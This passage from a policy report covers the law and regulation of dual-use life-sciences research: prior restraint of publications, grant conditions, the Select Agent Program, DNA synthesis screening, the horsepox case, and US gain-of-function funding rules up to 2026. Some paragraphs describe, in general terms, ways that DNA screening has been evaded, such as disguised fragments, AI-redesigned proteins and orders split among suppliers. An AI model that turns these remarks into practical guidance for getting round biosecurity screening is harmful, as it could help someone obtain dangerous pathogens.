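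- The censor has to prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it does.
- Within a brief period fixed in advance, the censor must either issue the licence or go to court. Any restraint in the meantime may only preserve the existing position, for the shortest time practicable.
- The courts must then reach a final decision promptly.

The justices worried that a censor would care less about free expression than a judge would, because a censor's job is to censor. They had evidence from Maryland, where the state's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case, and one of those appeals had taken six months. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rules to a local ordinance that gave officials 50 to 57 days to go to court, and found that too slow. The H5N1 papers waited four months between the NSABB's first advice and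 the government's decision to accept publication. If that process had been compulsory, with no judge involved, it would easily have failed to meet these rules.

Courts would find it harder to rule quickly on science than on films. A judge can watch a film in an afternoon and compare it with an established legal definition of obscenity. No such definition exists for dangerous biology, and the judge would depend on experts who disagree. In the *Progressive* case, Warren considered appointing a panel of experts but decided it would only add to the conflicting opinions he already had.

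Whether the government bans something or licenses it may matter more for products than for papers. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to apply the strict Pentagon Papers standard if the government classifies AI research to prevent its publication. They think a licence for releasing AI models has a better chance of surviving in court, partly because a well-designed approval process would give developers procedural protection.

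### Why the request was lawful, and what classification could have added

Kraemer and Gostin published *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* (2012) in *Science* while the H5N1 papers were still on hold. They concluded that the government's request to leave out the methods did not violate the First Amendment, because the request was non-binding by its own terms and the journals could refuse it without penalty. They thought the government could have violated the Constitution if it had forced the researchers to stop or the journals to withhold the papers, including through pressure such as a loss of funding.

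So the legality of a request depends on whether there is a threat behind it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a case about booksellers, the Supreme Court held that informal threats of prosecution can amount to unconstitutional censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it unanimously reaffirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf. Scientists who depend on federal grants may read a polite letter as a threat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dual Use Research*, a short note by an intern, suggests that refusing the NSABB's advice could cost a researcher money. But there is no sign that officials said anything like this in 2011, and the journal in the botulinum case felt free to refuse.

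Kraemer and Gostin considered the NSABB's process reasonable and preferable to legal mandates, partly because of a promised channel for sharing the full methods. That channel was never set up, which weakens their case for the NSABB's request as policy but does not affect the request's legality.

Classification gives the government its strongest legal basis for stopping a publication. A researcher who receives properly classified information under a security clearance must keep it secret, even after leaving government service. But the duty applies only to the person who accepted the clearance, so a newspaper or journal that obtains the information lawfully may still publish it. President Obama's 2009 order on classification told agencies not to classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security, but it let them classify scientific matters related to national security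 if they could identify or describe damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

Kraemer and Gostin worried about how much depends on the label the government gives to information. Agencies mark some material "controlled unclassified information", a version of the in-between category that the Fink committee had warned against. No court had directly ruled on whether agencies could use this label to restrict publication. If a court decided they couldn't, officials might classify the material instead, and challenges to classification decisions seldom succeed.

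Information held by the government is open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, so redacting a paper would achieve little if anyone could get the missing pages from NIH. Data that a university keeps for itself is usually out of reach, because the Supreme Court held in 1980 that federal grant funding alone does not make data an agency record. A 1999 amendment made an exception for grant-funded data that an agency cites in support of an action with the force of law. Sensitive but unclassified biology has no automatic exemption, so an agency holding the details might have to classify them to refuse a request.

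### Conditions on grants

Most American academic biology depends on federal money, so the government could try to get around the ban on censorship by putting conditions on grants. Although scientists can decline a grant, the doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions* limits what those conditions can require. The government may not make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it had no duty to offer.

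Kraemer and Gostin doubted that the government could require approval before publication of unclassified, federally funded research. They relied mainly on *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan*, a 1991 decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. NIH had offered a contract for artificial heart research that required researchers to get its approval before publishing or publicly discussing preliminary results. Stanford University objected to the clause and lost the contract to another university. Williams writes in *Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern, Public Health and Safety* that the court struck down the clause as applied to a university and ordered the government to give Stanford the contract without it.

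A year after Kraemer and Gostin wrote, the U.S. Supreme Court clarified the general rule in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Congress had refused anti-HIV funding to any organisation without a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The majority distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. The government could refuse to pay for the promotion of prostitution, but it could not make recipients adopt its opinion as their own, because they would then have to keep to it in their privately funded work too.

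The majority illustrated the line with two earlier cases. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court allowed a rule against abortion counselling in federally funded family planning projects because the clinics could still offer it through separate projects with other money. In a 1984 case, it struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters because even a station that got one percent of its budget from the government could not editorialise at all.

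NIH can clearly refuse to fund a certain experiment, because that only defines what the programme pays for. Requiring approval before publication is harder to defend, although NIH could argue that it is only supervising results it paid for. In *Rust*, the clinics could give the forbidden advice through a separate project, but a virologist could describe the result of a funded experiment outside the programme only by repeating the experiment with private money. The Stanford court made a similar point, and the justices in *Rust* singled out universities as a traditional sphere of free expression where the government has less room to attach conditions to its funding.

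The doubt therefore looks justified for a broad approval clause, but a court might uphold a narrow one. The Stanford decision came from a single trial court, and the government had a weak reason for secrecy, which was to protect patients from "unwarranted hope". Williams thinks a court might defer more to officials who feared a pandemic. She also notes that the Supreme Court has often split closely in this area, and that in 1998 it gave Congress wide latitude in setting criteria for competitive arts grants, as long as officials did not use them to penalise disfavoured views. She advises drafting any restriction on dual-use research as narrowly as possible.

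Agencies have kept using such clauses despite the uncertainty. A task force examined 138 awards with restrictive terms and found proposed limits on publication in 105 of them, according to its report, published by COGR, an association of research universities. Foreign laboratories have less protection. In 2020 the Supreme Court returned to the HIV funding rule and held that foreign organisations could not claim the same First Amendment rights as American ones, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc. II*. On that reasoning, NIH could more safely put a publication clause in a grant to Fouchier's centre in Rotterdam than in one to Kawaoka's university in Wisconsin, though the American journal would keep its own rights.

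### Punishment afterwards, and instructions for mass harm

White's warning to the newspapers raises the question of whether the government could prosecute after a dangerous paper is published. Lawyers call information that helps people commit crimes *crime-facilitating speech*. When Volokh (2004) surveyed the subject in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, the Supreme Court had never squarely decided how far the Constitution protects it.

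*Crime-Facilitating Speech*, the Berkman Center's notes of a talk by Volokh, mentions two lower-court cases. In one, a man pleaded guilty after putting bomb-making information on the web. In the other, the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, faced liability for aiding and abetting murder. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended to help criminals. The federal statute closest to biosecurity also depends on intent or knowledge. It bans distributing information about making weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, if the distributor intends it to be used in a violent federal crime or gives it to someone they know is planning one. The ban does not cover a virologist who writes for *Science* without that intent or knowledge.

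Some lawyers want speech to have more protection than this. An essay excerpted in Reason (2026) argues that courts should look for serious social harm in every crime committed by speech, so that prosecutors cannot avoid the First Amendment by charging solicitation instead of incitement. Volokh's proposal would protect most crime-facilitating speech but make an exception for information that could cause extraordinarily serious harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has lawful uses. People who think instructions for mass killing should fall outside the First Amendment altogether can base their argument on this exception.

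One argument for denying legal protection to instructions is that they work as tools. Readers can do damage just by following them, whereas a pamphlet has to persuade its readers first. That describes *Hit Man* quite well, but it also describes the methods section of every scientific paper. Courts could not remove protection from all instructions without removing it from most of experimental science. The argument is stronger for text that works with little further skill, and courts have had to consider a similar question with computer code. A virology protocol, however, usually takes a good deal of skill to follow.

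The size of the harm, which was Warren's concern, also matters. Suppose that a paper has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills ten million people. The expected death toll is a thousand, which a regulator of chemicals or aircraft would take seriously. Under Brennan's test the risk wouldn't count, because he ruled out any restraint that rested on "surmise or conjecture". This seems a fair criticism of the test. But nobody can measure the one in 10,000. If the real figure is one in ten billion, the expected death toll falls to a thousandth of a life, and a judge has no reliable way to tell the two cases apart. An official who needed only to assert a small chance of an enormous disaster could suppress nearly anything.

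The last premise is that a publisher cannot choose its readers. A journal reaches thousands of honest scientists and perhaps one person who wants to start an epidemic. In a criminal case, a wide audience tends to help the author because it suggests a lawful purpose. Someone who briefs three known extremists has no such defence. The stronger reply is that if the audience is the problem, the government should first try to provide a smaller one. If there were a working system for giving details to vetted readers, officials could argue for a much milder restriction than a ban.

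These replies allow a narrow exception for instructions that are likely to work, need little skill and have hardly any use except killing people. The H5N1 papers fall outside it because experts disagreed about how much the methods would help an attacker, and health agencies had a plausible use for the results.

### Proportionality in Europe

European judges start instead from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Its second paragraph allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes that include national security, public safety and the protection of health. The European Court of Human Rights takes "necessary" to mean that the restriction meets a pressing social need and is proportionate to it. Kraemer and Gostin describe a fairly similar test in the abstract of *The Limits of Government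 Regulation of Science*, where they ask whether information poses a genuine security risk and whether the restraint is the least restrictive alternative.

The Convention does not rule out prior restraints, but the European Court examines them with particular care. In 1991 it ruled on English injunctions that had stopped newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former British intelligence officer. The court accepted the injunctions for the period before the book was published in the United States in 1987, but found that keeping them in place after that violated the Convention, because the book's contents were no longer secret. Warren, by contrast, had kept his injunction in place even though the reports presented to him had been on open library shelves.

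A European government that wanted to remove the methods from a paper could argue that the interference was modest because the main finding would stay in print, and a court would weigh that interference against the danger. An American government would first have to overcome the presumption against the restriction. The European approach is more flexible, but it makes the court's decision harder for a scientist to predict.

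## Restricting materials and the people who handle them

Neither American nor European speech law gives anyone a right to possess anthrax, so a government can regulate dangerous pathogens without showing a judge that disaster is imminent. It can make laboratories register their pathogens, inspect the buildings, check the staff's criminal records and imprison people who break the rules. The United States does this mainly through the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run jointly.

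The programme grew out of a fraud case. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory worker in Ohio with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail. Owning plague was legal, so prosecutors charged him over false statements in the order. Congress responded in 1996 with rules on shipping dangerous agents, but laboratories that already had some could keep them without telling anyone until Congress passed further laws after the anthrax letters of 2001.

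### How the Select Agent Program works

An organism or toxin becomes a select agent when officials add it to a list by regulation. For human diseases, the health department must consider how badly exposure harms people, how the agent spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. The Department of Agriculture keeps its own list for animals and plants, which includes H5N1 because it harms poultry. Both departments must review their lists at least every two years. A laboratory can easily check whether an agent is listed, but the lists do not include viruses that nobody has discovered or made yet.

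The federal regulation in eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* bars a laboratory from possessing, using or transferring a listed agent without a certificate of registration. A certificate lasts at most three years. The laboratory must also write security and safety plans, accept inspections and appoint a Responsible Official, an employee who answers for compliance.

Each person who will have access then needs separate approval. The Responsible Official first sends the person's details to one of the two agencies, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*. The applicant submits a form and fingerprints to an FBI unit, which searches criminal, immigration and national security records, and the programme uses the result to decide whether to grant access. Staff whose duties never give them access to the agent need no check, though the Federal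 Select Agent Program's *FAQ* advises that a cleared colleague escort them.

The programme must refuse anyone whom federal law defines as a "restricted person":

- people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- fugitives from justice;
- unlawful users of controlled drugs;
- foreigners who are in the country illegally;
- people whom an authority has formally found mentally unfit or committed to a mental institution;
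- nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents;
- people who act for such a government or for a terrorist organisation;
- people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces.

It may also refuse someone the Attorney General reasonably suspects of terrorism, involvement with a violent group or being a foreign agent.

Laboratories must closely track the materials that cleared scientists use. They record where each stored stock came from, where it is, and who had access to it and when. They need permission before sending a sample elsewhere, and the recipient normally has to be registered too. They must immediately report any missing sample, even one that is later found.

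Most experiments don't need individual approval. The exceptions include making an agent resistant to a useful drug when it would not acquire that resistance naturally, making DNA that carries the genes for the most lethal toxins, and making certain combinations of the original SARS virus and the one that causes COVID-19. None of the exceptions covers making a virus more transmissible. A registered American laboratory could therefore have carried out Fouchier's H5N1 experiment in 2011 without special permission from the programme.

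Holding a select agent without registering is punishable by up to five years in prison, as is knowingly supplying one to an unregistered person. The maximum is ten years for a restricted person who holds an agent, and for anyone whose stock has no peaceful justification. Using an agent as a weapon is punishable by up to life in prison.

These rules do not require manuscript review, so a cleared scientist can send results to a journal without asking CDC or the FBI, although a grant may impose its own conditions. A scientist who fails the check cannot have access to the virus, but can still read everything in print about it, model its spread, write a review article or argue that the cleared laboratory has misread its data. The select agent rules do not limit what colleagues can tell a foreign visitor, though export law may.

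### Thefts, losses and the Butler case

Most of what outsiders know about accidents and thefts comes from reports that laboratories must file. Henkel, Miller and Weyant, in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (2012), counted 727 reports between 2004 and 2010. Investigators confirmed no thefts and one loss, of a shipment in transit. The great majority of the reports concerned releases, which include spills and needle pricks inside the laboratory. Eleven workers became infected, but none died or infected anyone else.

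The theft figure offers limited reassurance because counting vials can miss a theft. Microbes multiply, so a thief needs only a trace of a culture and can leave every vial in the freezer. For that reason, a National Research Council committee argued in 2009 that laboratories should concentrate on controlling access instead of counting vials.

Controlling access depends on trusting the people who have it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had researched anthrax for decades in US government laboratories, sent the 2001 letters. He died in 2008, before any trial. Tu later cited his case to question whether vetting could keep sensitive information from a hostile expert, and the same doubt applies to pathogens. Ivins kept his access for several years after the new checks began, because they could find only what was already on record. For the most dangerous agents, the programme has since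 added suitability assessments, in which employers look for warning signs in people who have already passed the checks.

The paperwork can also fail when everyone is honest. For more than a decade Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, shipped anthrax samples that its staff believed they had killed with radiation. In 2015 a commercial laboratory grew live bacteria from one sample, and officials traced shipments to nearly 200 laboratories. The transfer rules had not stopped these packages because they were documented as containing no select agent.

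The best-known prosecution from this period was that of Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University. In January 2003 he told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing, and dozens of FBI agents arrived. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it and said that investigators had misled him. Prosecutors eventually brought 69 charges. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts. Three concerned a package of plague samples that he had sent to Tanzania without the proper licence and labelling. The other 44 concerned money, chiefly payments from drug companies that he had kept from the university. He received a two-year sentence.

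None of the convictions was for possessing a select agent illegally, so the case provides little evidence of how prosecutors use that offence. Many scientists still took it as a warning about what might happen if they reported a missing sample. The hundreds of reports in the following years suggest that institutions kept reporting, but they cannot show how many individuals decided to keep quiet.

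### What the controls cost research

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus from before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

The field grew by most measures. More papers appeared each year, more people wrote them, newcomers arrived faster, and more institutions worked together. But authors also left the field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen among the *Klebsiella* researchers. The largest change was in cost. Select agent research became roughly two to five times as expensive, measured by papers per million dollars of research funding.

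The laws probably caused only part of that increase. Federal money for biodefence rose enormously at the same time, and some of it went on secure buildings, vaccine development and other work that produces few papers. Papers also appear years after the grant. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable rise in funding, so comparing the two fields cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the extra money. Counting papers also gives a minor finding the same weight as a major one. Still, locks, inspections and background checks plainly cost money, and this is the best available estimate of how much. The estimate leaves out the microbe collections that some laboratories destroyed instead of registering, a loss Casadevall and Imperiale described in 2010.

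The higher turnover somewhat supports the complaint that controls on people drive researchers out of the field. But Dias and colleagues could not tell why authors left or whether they were foreign, and more people were also entering the field. More suggestively, American anthrax researchers wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues even on projects that involved no live, virulent bacteria. Nobody needed clearance for that work, so the laws may have made researchers much more cautious than was legally necessary.

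The complaint about nationality is stronger, because this is the only restricted class that excludes people purely for where they come from. It is narrower than critics sometimes suggest, since it covers only the few countries on the terrorism list, and Chinese or Russian citizens can pass the check. (The 2026 bar on federally funded research in countries of concern is a separate rule.) But it bars an Iranian doctoral student without permanent residence from an entire area of laboratory work, whatever the student's own record.

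Officials can already refuse anyone they reasonably suspect of being a foreign agent, so the nationality rule only adds a ban on people they do not reasonably suspect. Its defenders can answer that the FBI has little access to records in Iran or North Korea, so a clean result means less for applicants from those countries. That is a fair reason for a slower, more thorough check but a weaker one for automatic refusal, particularly since the FBI attributes the worst known attack by a cleared scientist to an American.

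### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Keeping an inventory of stored pathogens does not stop someone who can have a virus made from scratch. Researchers showed that this was possible in 2002, when they synthesised poliovirus. By the middle of that decade, private groups had written screening software for DNA companies to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

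Companies that screen orders check both the order and the buyer. Software compares the requested sequence with "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Staff look into any match, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The company also confirms the customer's identity and, if the order is worrying, checks that they have a legitimate use for it. Under American guidance, people who pass such material on should do the same and keep records, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

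No US federal law makes companies screen every order for synthetic DNA or RNA, but a policy of 5 November 2026 puts heavy pressure on those that sell to universities. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the security non-profit NTI, describes the main provisions. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of the sequence) through a screener verified by NIST, the federal standards institute. They must also verify each customer's identity, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep the records for at least eight years.

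The same policy covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New ones will have to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with a limited exception for offline use. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the older arrangement relied mostly on suppliers certifying their own compliance. The new rules take full effect in October 2027. An institution that breaks them can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

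Private laboratories and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from any provider they like. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would close that gap. The Senate bill would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). One reason for the manufacturers' support is that firms that screen have to compete with firms that save the expense. In mid-November NTI was still urging lawmakers to merge the two bills and pass the result in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

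Britain has screening guidance but no legal duty to screen. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets "baseline expectations" for suppliers and buyers. By August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The American advocacy group ARI (2026) notes that the European Commission has included screening in its proposed biotech law. The proposal won't bind companies until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, which usually takes well over a year. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad sooner than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

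How much screening would stop is uncertain. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. A Microsoft-led team reported in 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could also get past screening software. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, Esvelt welcomes the new policy but thinks an attacker could still split an order into short pieces among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy leaves existing benchtop machines in use, and that people can modify a pathogen without synthesising it.

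Even Monrad and colleagues (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening research, no longer consider gene-length screening sufficient by itself, because of new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they call for checks on shorter fragments and on other suppliers, such as contract laboratories. Each addition would catch more dangerous orders but also delay more harmless ones, since a short sequence is more likely to match something innocent.

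### Horsepox

Better screening would probably not have stopped the DNA order that worried biosecurity experts most. A team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, bought DNA from a commercial supplier and used it to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct in nature. The work took six months and cost about $100,000. An American drug company paid for it, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

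Horsepox is not known to make people ill, and it was not a select agent. If a supplier had flagged the sequence anyway, it would have checked the customer and found an established poxvirus laboratory with a medical purpose. The American funding rules would not have applied either, because the laboratory was Canadian and the work was privately funded. Evans notified the authorities, but he later said they might not have fully appreciated the significance of the work.

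Critics feared that the project would show others how to make smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories. Two journals rejected the paper, including *Science*, which told the team that the work offered too little new biology to justify the burden of a dual-use review. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after the publisher's dual-use committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. The rejections delayed publication of the methods but did not keep the achievement secret, because Evans had described it to a World Health Organization committee in 2016 and the press had reported it in 2017.

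Only a method control could have stopped the experiment itself, such as a rule that anyone who wants to rebuild an extinct virus must first get a government's permission, whoever funds the work. Artifact controls matter more for what others do with the paper. Applying it to smallpox takes smallpox DNA and considerable skill. Making the smallpox virus without authorisation has been a federal crime since 2004, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, and its sequences are among the first that any screening system should catch. Nobody can withdraw the paper now, so its danger depends a good deal on how many companies would supply smallpox DNA without screening the order.

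## Restricting experiments through funding: from the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

The United States has no general law that requires scientists to get permission before making a pathogen more dangerous. The select agent rules require it for a few experiments, but otherwise the government controls methods mainly by choosing which experiments to fund. NIH and other agencies can refuse to fund an experiment without waiting for Congress and with little risk that a court will stop them. The next administration can change the funding rules just as easily, and every administration since 2012 has done so.

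Most of the argument has been about *gain-of-function research*, work that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. The disputed part makes pathogens more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. The government has tried several times to define that work precisely enough for a grant officer to recognise it.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

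The first attempt, the policy issued during the NSABB's March 2012 meeting, created a category called *dual-use research of concern*, or DURC: life sciences research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Akst, in *Risky Research Review*, reported that federal agencies had to review all the research they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins, including projects already under way. The list included highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola, plague, smallpox and the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. A project on one of these counted as DURC only if officials also expected it to have at least one of seven effects:

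- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- helping it resist useful drugs or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

When a project met the definition, the agency and the researchers agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, perhaps by changing the experiment or improving containment. If that was not enough, the agency could ask the researchers to leave details out of their papers, or it could classify the research or stop funding it.

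In February 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, HHS added a stricter test for bird flu research. It would fund work expected to produce an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between mammals only if the proposal met seven criteria, including that the researchers had no safer way to answer the question and that they expected to share the results broadly. HHS had sensibly learned from the failed attempt at redaction to decide whether it could accept publication before paying for the experiment.

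In September 2014 a second DURC policy required each university that worked with the 15 agents to set up a committee to do the first review, identify DURC and report it to the funding agency. Universities that did not comply could lose federal money. Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) noted that the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases, were not on the list. Rebecca Moritz, who worked on these rules at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, guessed that the government would eventually expand the list.

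The list was as easy to check as the select agent list, but it omitted both mousepox and horsepox. The policy would therefore not have covered the mousepox experiment, even though it grew out of the controversy over that experiment.

### The funding pause of October 2014

Three accidents at government laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. CDC staff sent anthrax samples to laboratories with weaker containment, wrongly believing the bacteria were dead, and may have exposed dozens of workers. Employees on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room. The CDC then disclosed that it had contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu virus with H5N1 and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory, where the chickens that received it died.

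None of these was a gain-of-function experiment, but they mattered because defenders of the H5N1 work had relied on the high standards of the best laboratories, which were supposed to include the CDC's.

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to pause such work voluntarily. Flu researchers had started a pause themselves in 2012, but the government decided when the 2014 pause would end.

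The pause initially affected 21 NIH projects. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH eventually let ten of them proceed, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice, which do not normally catch it, so that they could test treatments. Despite that purpose, the work met the pause's definition because it would make the virus more harmful to a mammal.

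Critics say that the pause also missed work it should have stopped. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, writes that NIH kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH has denied that the work met its definition of gain-of-function research. The money went through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. In 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth whether its plan to combine parts of different bat viruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth answered that nobody had shown that these viruses infect people. NIH accepted this on the condition that the researchers stop work and notify the agency if any hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

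Mice infected with one of the hybrids later became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report the result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so the episode does not show how the pandemic began. NIH and EcoHealth had decided privately whether the pause applied, and the case shows that a rule based on expected results depends heavily on who predicts them. In January 2025, HHS barred EcoHealth from receiving federal money for five years.

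### Review by the health department, 2017 to 2024

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) described the replacement policy, Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), as an extra layer of review before the final funding decision. P3CO applied to a proposal if officials could reasonably expect the work to make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, and the result would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It had no list of agents. NIH was to send such proposals to a panel in its parent department, HHS. The panel assessed them against eight criteria and advised whether to fund them.

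The panel reviewed three projects in its first five years. It approved a project in Kawaoka's laboratory to continue work on how bird flu spreads. HHS did not announce the decision, and the press revealed it in 2019. Britschgi writes that the panel let almost everything it reviewed proceed without changes.

A count of three could mean that very little research was dangerous enough to need review, or that NIH referred too little of it for review. Outsiders could not tell which, because HHS kept its deliberations secret and NIH chose what to refer. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that HHS set a clearer standard for what researchers could "reasonably" anticipate.

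COVID-19 revealed another weakness in the definition. The disease kills a small proportion of the people infected, so a similar virus might not have counted as virulent enough for review. The NSABB began reconsidering the rules in January 2020 but put the work aside to concentrate on the pandemic (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). Zimmer and Mueller (2022) describe a draft that would extend review to pathogens with lower death rates. They also report that the board had discussed software that might identify ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

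The Biden administration issued the resulting policy in May 2024. It merged DURC and P3CO into one scheme with two categories:

- *Category 1* covered a much longer list of agents, including all the select agents, and nine experimental outcomes. Universities and funding agencies reviewed this research.
- *Category 2* covered research that could produce or strengthen a pathogen with pandemic potential, now including one that caused only moderate disease. It needed review at the level of the government department.

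University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the policy would put more studies under review but was narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules since the H5N1 experiments, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He thought the policy was clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would tell the public so little about the research it approved. Funding agencies would still decide which projects needed the stricter review.

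Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required OSTP, the White House science office, to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

### The 2025 order and the forty suspended projects

The order defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work on an infectious agent or toxin that enhances its ability to cause disease or increases its transmissibility. The definition also listed seven outcomes, which the Congressional Research Service noted were similar to those in earlier DURC policies, and required that the research be capable of causing "significant societal consequences". The order called for ending federal funding of such research in "countries of concern" and suspending it inside the United States until the new policy was ready. It also called for a strategy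 on privately funded work, which no earlier policy had covered.

NIH acted first, and two days after the order it stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research. On 18 June it announced that it would suspend or end existing projects. Grantees had until 30 June to tell NIH about any work that met the definition, including unfunded collaborations, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

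In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects, a choice that pleased almost nobody. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so few experts consider it a likely source of a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens.

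Hardly any virology projects were on the list. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who had opposed funding the H5N1 experiments, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting projects in their own portfolios. He said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses should have been there. Ebright is a long-standing opponent, and we can't tell from the list alone why officials left projects off it. But the definition was aimed at pandemics, and it caught tuberculosis research while missing most virology, so either its wording or the way it was applied was flawed.

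Critics also did not trust the people in charge of the policy. Jeffery Taubenberger, whom Britschgi describes as a longtime proponent of gain-of-function research, had become head of the NIH institute that funds most work on infectious diseases. Two outside advisers who favoured strict rules, Bryce Nickels and Edward Hammond, lost their positions in August. Nickels said the internal arguments had been about how much the public could see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. In response to similar criticism, NIH said that it strongly supported the order and that OSTP was leading the policy.

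The 2 September 2025 deadline passed with no new policy. Ebright thought the administration might eventually restrict only research in China and other countries of concern.

### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The policy that finally appeared went further than Ebright had feared. OSTP released it on 28 July 2026, with a date of 20 July, and applied it to research in the United States and abroad. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Under DURC and P3CO, a project that met the definition could go ahead with safeguards, but the new policy bars federal agencies from funding it.

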